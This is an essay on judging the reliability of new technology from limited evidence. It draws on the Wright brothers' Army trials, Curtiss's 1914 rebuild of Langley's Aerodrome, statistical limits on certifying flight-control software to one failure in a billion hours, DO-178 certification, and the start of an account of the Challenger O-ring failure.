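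The Wrights now thought the aeroplane was ready for practical use. The US Army had rejected their first offers without investigating them, but in December 1907 it invited bids for a flying machine. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation (2007), the machine had to carry two people at 40 miles an hour, have a range of 125 miles, steer in any direction, and land undamaged where it had taken off. The Army would pay more for a faster machine and less for a slower one, down to a minimum of 36 miles an hour. *In Their Own Words*, a history of the Wrights' dealings with the Army, notes that the brothers had never carried a passenger, flown faster than 35 miles an hour, or gone further than 24 miles. They signed a contract in February 1908 (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Wright Brothers, 1907*), so they were relying on what they knew about their machines to promise performance they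 had not yet demonstrated.

That May, they returned to the dunes for 22 practice flights, including the first with a passenger. By then the brothers had made roughly 170 powered flights without a death. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of death as high as nearly 2% per flight. The figure is rough, since the flights involved several machines and most lasted less than a minute, but it shows that the record gave a passenger little reassurance.

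On 17 September 1908, Orville was flying Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge at Fort Myer, near Washington, when a propeller cracked and cut a wire bracing the tail. The aeroplane dived into the ground, killing Selfridge and breaking Orville's leg and several ribs. Newcomb had described an accident much like this one, caused by a mechanical fault that a ship would have survived. He was wrong to think that every breakdown would be fatal, because a pilot whose engine stops can glide down, as Wilbur did in 1905. But some breakdowns were fatal, and four years of safe flying had not shown how common those would be.

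Orville completed the trials in the summer of 1909. In the speed test he carried a passenger for ten miles at just under 43 miles an hour, and the Army accepted the machine on 2 August. The Army's specification allowed three attempts at the speed trial and three at the endurance trial, and required only one success in each. A machine with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would pass such a trial 87.5% of the time. The Army therefore knew that the machine could meet the specification, but it would have needed a much longer series of trials to learn how often an ordinary pilot would get home safely.

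Over the next two decades, aeroplanes still failed too often to be dependable. The US Post Office flew mail with its own pilots from 1918 until 1927, and more than thirty of them died in crashes. By then aeroplanes had crossed continents and oceans, so they could clearly fly from one city to another, but the Post Office's record was far short of the modern target for flight-control systems of one failure in a billion hours.

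### Langley's two failures

Samuel Langley seemed much more likely than the Wrights to fly first. He was a distinguished scientist and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, and the War Department was paying for his work. In May 1896, he flew an unmanned model with a steam engine, and a later model with a petrol engine also flew. The physicist Albert Zahm later described Langley's full-size machine, the Aerodrome, as a duplicate of the petrol model on four times the scale.

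Newcomb's rule applies to this enlargement. An exact copy four times as long has 16 times the wing area and 64 times the weight. A builder can avoid the extra weight by making the parts proportionally thinner, but Newcomb had pointed out that this weakens the machine. The successful models were therefore weak evidence about the strength of the full-size wings. The Wrights had also relied on models, but they tested their conclusions on gliders that carried a person before attempting powered flight. Langley went straight from models to a full-size powered machine, launched by catapult from the roof of a houseboat and carrying his engineer, Charles Manly.

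The first launch, on 7 October 1903, sent the Aerodrome nose-first into the river. On 8 December, its rear wings collapsed as it left the catapult. Langley maintained that the launching gear had snagged the machine both times, and that it had therefore never had a chance to fly. An Army observer agreed that a bracing post had caught. This was a reasonable defence, though a limited one. An aeroplane that fails because of a faulty catapult may still be able to fly.

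The other possible explanation was that the wings were too weak. In 1981, the NASA engineers Wilmer Reed, Rodney Ricketts and Robert Doggett tested the restored wings and concluded that they had very probably twisted under load until the structure failed. In 2004, Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models in a wind tunnel and found that a launch from the houseboat would have overloaded the wings. The two explanations are compatible, since a snagged post could have twisted wings that were already too flexible. Nobody had this evidence in 1903, and Langley ran out of money before he could try again.

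### The rebuilt Aerodrome of 1914

By 1914, the Wrights had won a patent case against Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer. Two months after the decision, Charles Walcott, Langley's successor at the Smithsonian, hired Curtiss to find out whether the Aerodrome could fly. If it could, Curtiss might be able to argue that the Wrights' patent deserved less protection. Zahm, who had been an expert witness for Curtiss in the case, represented the Smithsonian at the tests.

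Curtiss replaced the catapult with floats and launched the machine from a lake at Hammondsport, New York. He also made many other changes. Orville Wright later listed 35 points of comparison between the original machine and Curtiss's version. Charles Abbot, Walcott's successor, published the list in full and accepted it as factually correct. The main differences are listed below.

| Part | 1903 | 1914 |
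|---|---|---|
| Depth of the wing's curve, relative to its width | 1 in 12 | 1 in 18 |
| Front edge of the wing | Thin wire | Rounded spar |
| Ribs | Hollow | Mostly new, of solid laminated wood |
| Central spar of the wing | Unreinforced | Reinforced from below |
| Posts bracing each pair of wings from below | One, more than two feet ahead of the central spar | Four, with the main support directly under the spar |
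| Tail | Normally fixed in flight | Movable up and down, and later from side to side |
| Sideways balance | Upward slant of the wings | The same, with help from the rudder or tail |
| Engine | Dry batteries and an early carburettor | Magneto and a car-type carburettor |
| Propellers | Langley's | Langley's, reshaped to resemble early Wright blades |
| Weight with pilot | 850 pounds | 1,170 pounds |

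*Making the Aerodrome Airworthy*, a history of the rebuilding, explains that the frame was much weaker than Curtiss's team had expected and that the old engine would not run properly. The team also changed the curve of the wings from 1 in 12 to 1 in 18, as the Wrights had done when their 1901 glider disappointed them.

Curtiss took off several times in May and June, and the longest hop with Langley's engine lasted about five seconds. Curtiss's team then installed an 80-horsepower Curtiss engine with a single propeller at the front, and the machine flew much better from September. On 1 October its longest flight lasted 65 seconds, and after further changes it flew 20 miles, the length of the lake. None of its three pilots turned it by more than a few degrees.

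Zahm (1915), in *The First Man-Carrying Aeroplane Capable of Sustained Free Flight*, argued that these flights vindicated Langley. He wrote that the engine, wings, rudders and propellers were "substantially as they had been in 1903". By his figures, the Aerodrome originally weighed 830 pounds. With floats it was about 40% heavier, yet it rose from the lake under its original engine. With the Curtiss engine, its wings carried about 85% more than the original weight without breaking. Manly had also measured nearly 100 pounds more thrust from the original engine in 1903 than the team usually got from it at Hammondsport. Zahm reasoned that if the machine could take off with more weight and less thrust, the lighter original could have flown easily.

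A bridge that holds a loaded lorry will also hold an empty one, provided the bridge has not been altered. The wings that carried the extra weight at Hammondsport had new ribs, reinforced spars and different bracing, so Zahm was using the strength of the repaired wings as evidence for the strength of the originals. His evidence for sustained flight had a similar flaw, since it came from flights with the Curtiss engine. A machine with Langley's wings, bracing and engine as he had left them had not flown for even five seconds.

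Zahm's account of the controls is also hard to reconcile with an affidavit of his that Orville quotes in his list. Zahm wrote in his report that the pilot had "the same general system of control as in 1903", but he had sworn in the affidavit that the pilots balanced the machine sideways by a method identical in principle to the Wrights'. Langley had given his pilot no such control.

The Smithsonian put the Aerodrome on display and, after a few years, labelled it the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight". The word "capable" made the claim difficult to refute. Everyone knew that the machine had failed in 1903, but the Smithsonian was claiming only that it could have succeeded. Orville objected that the machine used in the tests was substantially different and had been rebuilt by a man with a financial interest in the result. In 1928, he sent the original Wright aeroplane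 to a museum in London in protest.

The dispute ended in 1942, when Abbot published *The 1914 Tests of the Langley "Aerodrome"*. He regretted that the Smithsonian had employed Curtiss and had mentioned only the changes that the floats required. The 1914 flights were made on an altered machine, long after flying had become common, and he wrote that they "did not warrant" the claim that the Aerodrome of 1903 could have flown. Abbot did not claim that it could not have flown, and he left it to experts to decide what the tests implied about Langley's design.

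### What a repair does to the evidence

Littlewood advised restarting the count of successes after a repair. The Aerodrome shows why successes after a repair should not be credited to the original machine either. They are evidence about the repaired machine, and about the original only if the repairs did not affect the result. A repairer usually makes changes because he expects them to affect it.

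The best way to find out is to undo the changes one at a time, and Curtiss's team eventually undid one. In June 1915, they removed the frame that braced the rear wings and fitted something closer to Langley's single post. *Making the Aerodrome Airworthy* reports that the rear wings collapsed, as they had in December 1903. Orville's brother Lorin, who was visiting under a false name, saw it happen. This trial did not use a catapult, so a catapult could not have caused the collapse. One trial on an old and much-altered machine does not settle the matter, but it is more direct evidence about the original wings than all the successful flights of the previous autumn.

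The repairs also brought in knowledge that Langley did not have. Curtiss had been building aeroplanes for years and knew where wings needed bracing and what a pilot needed to control, so the hops of 1914 were partly due to a decade of other people's flying. Whenever an expert revives a failed prototype or program, the expert's knowledge contributes to the result in the same way. A success may show that the general idea was workable, but it provides little evidence about whether the inventor's own version would have worked.

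Later accounts can easily make it unclear which machine flew. Linda Hall Library's online exhibition *The Return of Langley's Aerodrome* notes that Curtiss changed the machine significantly, beyond adding floats, but it also describes the flight of 17 September 1914 as a success for the Aerodrome without mentioning that the machine was using Curtiss's engine.

The rule also applies to the Wrights. Their 24-mile flight in 1905 was not evidence that the 1903 machine could have flown that far, because they had built two new machines since then. Dependability improved over a series of designs and as the two pilots became more skilled. This did the Wrights no harm, because nobody needed the first machine to be dependable, but it would have mattered to someone who had bought it.

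### Early aircraft as an argument

People who defend a new technology often tell stories like Newcomb's. In arguments about AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has used one about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the hope of extracting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Such a story shows that eminent experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible, which few people deny. Experts have also been right, as they were about the perpetual-motion machine. Advocates and opponents can therefore always find an example in the history of science, whatever the truth about the technology in question, so neither side's example is much evidence about it. Better evidence would be how often such experts turn out to be right.

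Newcomb had anticipated this reply, complaining in 1901 that people answered every objection by pointing to past wonders. He gave examples of hopes that had failed. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle before proving it impossible by the permitted methods. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to bring down rain with explosives. He was right that earlier wonders do not show that the next one is possible, but he was wrong to treat the failures of earlier inventors, along with a law that set no definite limit, as almost a proof that flight was impossible.

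In one joke about critics who keep raising the standard, engineers must be decades away from real flight because no aeroplane has ever caught a goat or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest. The joke fairly mocks critics who insist that a machine do everything its natural model does, since buyers don't need aeroplanes to do these things. But the same joke can also be used to mock a comparison that matters. A hummingbird stays steady in violent wind, whereas on 17 December 1903 a gust threw Orville's machine sideways during the third flight and another wrecked it on the ground. The Army needed an aeroplane that was steady in wind. Whether a shortcoming counts depends much more on what the buyer wants the machine to do than on how closely it resembles a bird.

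The opposite error is to treat any early success as a first step towards the goal. In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI researchers of this mistake, which he called the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the charge better known. Dreyfus compared it to thinking that someone who has climbed a hill, and is therefore closer to the sky, will reach it by climbing more hills.

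Langley's model of 1896 was a first step of this kind. It flew well, but the larger machine he built to the same design crashed into the river. Hiram Maxim had also built a large machine in the 1890s that lifted itself from its rails, and Newcomb noted that Maxim never followed it up. The Wrights' first flights, by contrast, led to a flight of 24 miles within two years. In other fields, such as self-driving cars, the equivalent wait has lasted decades. An observer who knew only that each machine had left the ground could not have told which inventor was on the right path. The Wrights were better placed because they had measured each main part separately, could say which problem remained, and could work on it in short flights that rarely hurt anyone. Langley could not learn this way because each test of his full-size machine risked destroying it.

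Bar-Hillel warned that an early success does not guarantee the rest, but the rest may still follow. In January 1904, a sceptic could have accused the Wrights of the first-step fallacy. He would have been right that a flight of 852 feet did not prove that anyone would fly across a continent, but wrong to conclude that nobody would.

People also tend to remember inventions that succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 projects achieve a first demonstration and 100 of them become dependable, but histories record 90 of the successes and only 45 of the 900 failures, because few readers are interested in failed machines. Two thirds of the recorded projects will then be successes, although the true proportion is one in ten. These numbers are invented, but anyone who reasons from famous inventions is using a sample with this kind of bias. Even the Aerodrome is unusual among failed machines, because a national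 museum argued for it.

A less biased sample of early aviation would include the airship. Newcomb thought a very large one was the best hope for flight with existing knowledge. A German company was carrying paying passengers in airships by 1910, several years before the first scheduled aeroplane service, and by the 1930s airships were crossing the Atlantic on regular passenger routes. That business ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. In 1910, anyone judging by passengers carried would have had good reason to favour the airship. Anyone who now argues that a new machine will develop as early aircraft did has to explain why it resembles the aeroplane more than the airship.

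## Flight-control software: showing fewer than one failure in a billion hours

The Wrights learned how dependable their aeroplanes were by flying them, because they failed often enough for a few hundred flights to reveal the main dangers. On a modern airliner, the most critical systems are supposed to fail so rarely that nobody can expect to see a failure in testing. Software is the hardest case. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and calculate how far to move the surfaces that steer the aircraft, so a wrong command at the wrong moment could kill everyone on board.

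### Where the billion comes from

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", a phrase used in the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988). This usually means a probability below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or fewer than one failure in a billion hours.

The figure began with accident statistics. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators aimed for no more than one catastrophic system failure in ten million hours. But checking a design against that limit required analysing all its systems together. The aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) explains that regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each one occurrence in a billion hours.

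Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a calculation that makes a target of fewer than one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) look reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly about nine hours a day for 30 years, they fly about 100 million hours in total. Over that time, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each aircraft had 100 such systems, the fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average.

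### More than a million years of testing

The obvious way to check whether the software meets the target is to run it and wait for failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long that would take.

They start with the probability $p$ that an input arriving in service makes the program fail. If the program receives $K$ inputs an hour, it handles $Kt$ of them in $t$ hours, and the probability of at least one failure is

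$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}.$$

The approximation is very close when $p$ is tiny. It describes a system with a constant failure rate of $Kp$ per hour, which on average runs for $1/(Kp)$ hours before it fails.

Butler and Finelli's example is a system that is allowed a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. This is ten times stricter than the usual target of $10^{-9}$ per hour, and it requires an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. If testers run $n$ copies at once, the first failure will take an average of $10^{10}/n$ hours to appear. The middle column below gives Butler and Finelli's results, and the last column applies the same formula to the usual target.

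| Copies on test | Expected wait if the limit is $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight | Expected wait if the limit is $10^{-9}$ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 114,155 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 11,415 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 1,141 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 11 years |

Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. Even a completed test would measure reliability poorly, because a single failure leaves the true average time to failure uncertain by a factor of more than 100 at 95% confidence.

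Testers can save time by running the software faster than it would run in service. If a system receives one input a day in service but can process each in a tenth of a second, testers could run the necessary number of inputs in about 16 months. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second and uses most of its computer's capacity to keep up. Somebody also has to check whether each output was right, which may take longer than producing it.

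Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a short reassessment of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the checker can be trusted. A billion simulated hours without a reported failure are weak evidence of reliability if the checker cannot recognise the failures that matter.

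### Why fixing faults does not close the gap

When a program fails in testing, testers repair the fault that caused the failure. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable a program has become after the latest repair. If reliability improves regularly enough, perhaps testers could repair faults for a while and then extrapolate the trend to one failure in a billion hours.

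Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters, so 23 repairs would be enough to meet the target for a ten-hour flight. But testers have to find a fault before they can repair it, and on the same curve the 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 100 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that a trend fitted to a few repairs continues while the failure rate falls by another eleven orders of magnitude.

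Data from a military-style command and control system show the same diminishing returns on a smaller scale. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems studied in the 1980s, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

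Repairs can also introduce new faults. In some large programs with a long history of repairs, another repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer should expect of a program that has passed its whole test without failing, if the observer knows nothing else about it. They begin by giving every possible value of the failure rate $\lambda$ equal weight, much as Laplace did for success rates.

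A program with failure rate $\lambda$ survives $t_0$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. After a clean test of that length, each rate therefore deserves weight in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so low rates gain at the expense of high ones. For the weights to add up to 1, they have to be multiplied by $t_0$. The probability of surviving another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ under these weights:

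$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, the even chance that Littlewood cites. After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has about a 1% chance of failing on its next ten-hour flight. It would need to have already run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

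Few engineers start out so ignorant, and someone with good reasons to trust a program could become confident after a shorter test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer must already put the chance at 46% before the test, and 1,000 hours without a failure raise it to 50%. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from the initial belief, so it depends on how good the observer's reasons for that belief were.

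### Other reasons for confidence

In other branches of engineering, designers can allow a margin of safety. If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold five, so a test under a heavy load is good evidence about lighter ones. Software failures, by contrast, usually come from particular combinations of events. A program may handle the values 9,999 and 10,001 correctly and fail at 10,000, and there may be no quantity that testers can increase to make the test harder.

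Experience with similar products may help. Some complex software has been very reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to measure how similar two programs are. They ask whether automatic landing software is similar to fly-by-wire software, and if so, how similar.

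Even if every earlier project by the same team were a fair comparison, there would be few of them. By Laplace's rule, ten successes in ten projects still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next project fails. To count as a success, an earlier product would also have to have reached the required reliability, which nobody could have shown without a very long period of use.

Confidence in a development method is hard to justify for the same reason. In their reassessment, Littlewood and Strigini complained that after twenty years there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success.

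Engineers can also use formal proof, which means writing a precise mathematical description of what a program should do and then proving that the code does it. The proof may contain a mistake, although better tools reduce that risk. A deeper problem is that the proof is about a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real aircraft.

An observer could combine all of this evidence. A program that comes from a good team and has passed a long test deserves more confidence than a program with only one of these advantages. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the increase would not be dramatic, because no piece of the evidence is strong.

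### Separate programs that fail together

Redundancy seems more promising because it works well for hardware. Three computers with separate cases and power supplies rarely break down at the same moment, so engineers can compare their outputs and ignore one that disagrees with the other two. Applying this to software requires three teams to each write their own version of the program.

If each version fails on an input with probability $p$, and the versions fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability

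$$3p^2-2p^3.$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$, this is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers could establish the rate for each version with about five weeks of failure-free running, whereas testing the whole system directly would take tens of thousands of years.

The saving comes entirely from the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli calculate that without it, the same three versions could form a system that never fails or one with a 1% chance of failing in any given hour.

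In the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood gives difficult inputs as one cause, and their effect can be large. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random 10% of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000, even though the two teams made unrelated mistakes.

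Voting still helped. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes Les Hatton's later calculation from Knight and Leveson's data that three versions with a majority vote were five to nine times as reliable as one. If the versions had failed at the same rate but independently of each other, three would have been nearly 500 times as reliable as one.

Better programs might come closer to failing independently, but testing could not show it. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

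### Certifying the process

Regulators responded to these difficulties by certifying how developers produce the software. The main standard is DO-178, from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Developers assign each piece of software a level, from A, if its failure could be catastrophic, down to E, if a failure would not affect safety. The level determines how thoroughly they must write down requirements, trace the code back to them, and review and test the result. They do not have to measure a failure rate. According to a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary degree. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, repeats this judgement and warns that a software level does not imply any particular failure rate.

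Littlewood and Strigini criticized this policy. They wrote that regulators demand a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody can prove that a product has achieved it, accept other evidence that is insufficient. The FAA guidance they cite had left software faults out of the $10^{-9}$ requirement. Littlewood and Strigini replied that if the figure comes from an analysis of risk, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

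Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor defend the standard. Both work for software safety firms, and Tudor's firm sells tools for formal verification. They argue that it was right to reject statistical measures, because a program does not have the same chance of failing each time it runs. A program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535 may work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours before failing. Running a million copies for an hour each is also not the same as running one copy for a million hours, since some faults appear only after a program has run for a long time.

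These examples are sound, and the last one counts against Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies. They show that a clean record may be even weaker evidence of reliability than the formulas imply, which makes certifying software harder but does not make probability the wrong way to think about it. In their 2011 reassessment, Littlewood and Strigini point out that people who disagree about certification methods are disagreeing about which one will lead to fewer accidents. That is a question about frequencies, even if nobody can yet answer it precisely.

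Regulators also disagree about whether a careful process is enough. Daniels and Tudor report that, at a meeting one of them attended, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would not accept a careful process as the only protection against an error that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls. The draft document behind this position was never formally issued, and the FAA takes a different view.

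### The fleet record

The best evidence for DO-178 is its service record. In 2021, 27,012 commercial jets were in service. Daniels and Tudor know of no accident in passenger service that destroyed an aircraft because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements.

At nine hours a day, a fleet of that size flies about 90 million hours a year. Even allowing for smaller fleets and older software in earlier decades, the record probably exceeds a billion hours. By the rule of three, a billion hours with no such accident are compatible with a rate of at most three per billion hours for all of an aircraft's software together. This record is far stronger evidence than any pre-service test could have provided, and Daniels and Tudor are right that the situation looks better than it did in 1993.

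Software can carry out its requirements correctly and still contribute to an accident, however. In 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its software had delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust that would have slowed it, because it was required to wait until both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight. In 2007, another A320 overran the runway in São Paulo after the pilot pulled back only one of the two thrust levers, when the software required both. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a single sensor failed.

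Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should concentrate on writing better requirements, and the four accidents support that conclusion. Adding them to the record would still leave an average of only a few per billion flight hours, but the rate varies greatly between aircraft. A system that meets the $10^{-9}$ target has about a 10% chance of causing one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The 737 MAX had two in less than two years, with fewer than 400 aircraft in service. Decades of safe flying by other airliners had been poor evidence about a new function with a new mistake in its requirements.

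The record also reflects the actions of pilots and backup systems, which can prevent a software failure from causing an accident. So it is better evidence about whole aircraft than about the failure rate of any one program.

### Asking less of the software

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be so extremely reliable. Britain's nuclear industry had a rule of this kind, which barred anyone from claiming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

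The Sizewell B reactor shows how this can work. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how it was licensed in the early 1990s. Its owners had to present a safety case, a documented argument supported by evidence that the plant was safe enough to operate. The reactor had a main protection system that relied on software and a simpler backup that did not. The original plan required the software to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this.

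Reviewers then re-examined the argument for the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be reliable enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the backup. Regulators accepted this figure based on the development process and a detailed analysis of the code. After the reactor was licensed, engineers tested the software on many representative demands, and the results supported the claim with high confidence.

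Aircraft offer fewer opportunities of this kind. A reactor's protection system acts only in an emergency and can then shut the reactor down, while flight-control software has to work throughout the flight and, as Newcomb complained, an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air for repairs.

Bishop and colleagues also examined a piece of reasoning that they had met during such reviews. An expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and so treats one in 1,000 as completely safe to assume. This sounds cautious. But the expert has said nothing about the other 1%, and in the worst case it represents a system that always fails. The overall probability of failure could then be as high as

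$$0.99 \times 10^{-5} + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.01,$$

or ten times the supposedly safe figure. Without further evidence, the expert would need to be more than 99.9% confident to justify one in 1,000. By the same reasoning, a claim of $10^{-9}$ would leave room for less than one chance in a billion that the argument behind it is badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this approach "very unforgiving" until a long period of failure-free operation adds to the expert's initial beliefs, since such a period rules out the worst possibilities.

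### The chance that a program has no faults

A program with no dangerous faults will never fail dangerously. So if the probability that a program has no such faults is $P$, the probability that it runs without a dangerous failure for any period, even the whole life of a fleet, is at least $P$. Researchers call $P$ the probability of perfection, or of fault-freeness.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply the idea to aircraft. Regulators do not want a given catastrophic failure to occur during the operational life of an aircraft type. In the example of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the $10^{-9}$ target has about a 90% chance of avoiding such a failure. Someone who is 90% sure that the software has no catastrophic faults can claim the same chance without showing that the software meets the target.

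Regulators would still worry about the other 10%. If the software does have a fault, it might fail on one flight in a hundred. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore combine the initial belief with a record of clean operation. Suppose that a faulty version would fail on each demand with probability $q$, and that the system has already survived $m$ demands. The probability that it survives another $m$ is

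$$\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{2m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{m}}.$$

A fault with a large $q$ would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and one with a tiny $q$ is unlikely to cause a failure in the next $m$ demands. The worst value of $q$ is somewhere in between, and it gives a lower limit that holds whatever one believes about how often faulty versions fail.

For an observer who initially thinks the program is as likely as not to be faultless, the lower limit is about 83%. With an initial belief of 90%, it is about 97%. After the same failure-free record, Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed observer put the chance at only 50%, because that observer's assumptions gave no weight to the possibility that the program never fails. For longer periods ahead, the lower limit gradually falls back to $P$.

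$P$ is hard to justify. An engineer might point to earlier programs from the same team, but no one can be certain that those programs were faultless, even though they survived careful inspection and years of use. Strigini and Povyakalo reply that the calculation still works if the earlier programs were very close to faultless. The engineer must still decide whether the new program is like the old ones.

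An engineer might also point to the methods used to find faults. In a 2018 trial that Daniels and Tudor describe, organisers planted 48 errors in six pieces of car software. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. The formal-methods tool made by Tudor's firm was much faster and also found an error that nobody had planted. This is encouraging, but planted errors may be easier to find than those that survive a real project. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was counting how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Such a count would be direct evidence about $P$.

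The argument is most convincing for simple programs. Littlewood and Strigini contrast a nuclear protection system, which might need only a few lines of code, with the vast networks of software that control air traffic. They also reject the idea, often attributed to them, that no one can ever support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much reliability anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

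Strigini and Povyakalo define a fault as anything that makes the software behave unsafely, including errors in its requirements. A proof that the 737 MAX software matched its requirements would therefore not have shown that it was faultless in this sense.

### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178 relies on people writing requirements and tracing the code back to them. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. People cannot directly understand the resulting design or trace its details to what the system is meant to do, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on a draft standard for such systems. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, adds that these systems' performance depends heavily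 on their data and may be sensitive to changes in operating conditions.

The argument from perfection is of little use for a program that recognises runways in camera images, because nobody expects it to be right about every image. The draft standard instead treats safety as reaching a required level of performance with an acceptable error rate. This again requires measuring failure rates, which DO-178 avoids.

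The first edition will cover only programs that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any function above level C, so developers could not use it to certify flight controls whose failure would be catastrophic. SAE and EUROCAE call this limit a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also makes testing much more practical, because level C is for failures that aviation guidance allows up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 hours without failure, or about four months with 100 copies running continuously, provided that the test conditions are representative.

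SAE and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. The responsible committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee expects to finish a study of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) in June 2027.

EASA is also writing rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with little or no human intervention. The agency insists that AI must not lower the level of safety it expects, but developers still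 have to work out how to show that they have reached that level. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA has set objectives, but that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

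## Spacecraft: past successes taken as proof of safety

Commercial jets have flown for so many hours that their record is real evidence about rare failures. NASA's space shuttle had flown only 24 times, bringing its crew home each time, when *Challenger* took off on 28 January 1986. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven astronauts died. Hot gas had leaked past a seal in a booster rocket joint. Gas had already damaged seals of the same type on earlier flights.

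### Damaged seals and the "safety factor of three"

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep burning gas from escaping. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but some came back partly eaten away, and gas had blown past others. *An Accident Rooted in History*, part of the Rogers Commission's official report on the Challenger disaster, describes how NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise that the joint was faulty, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

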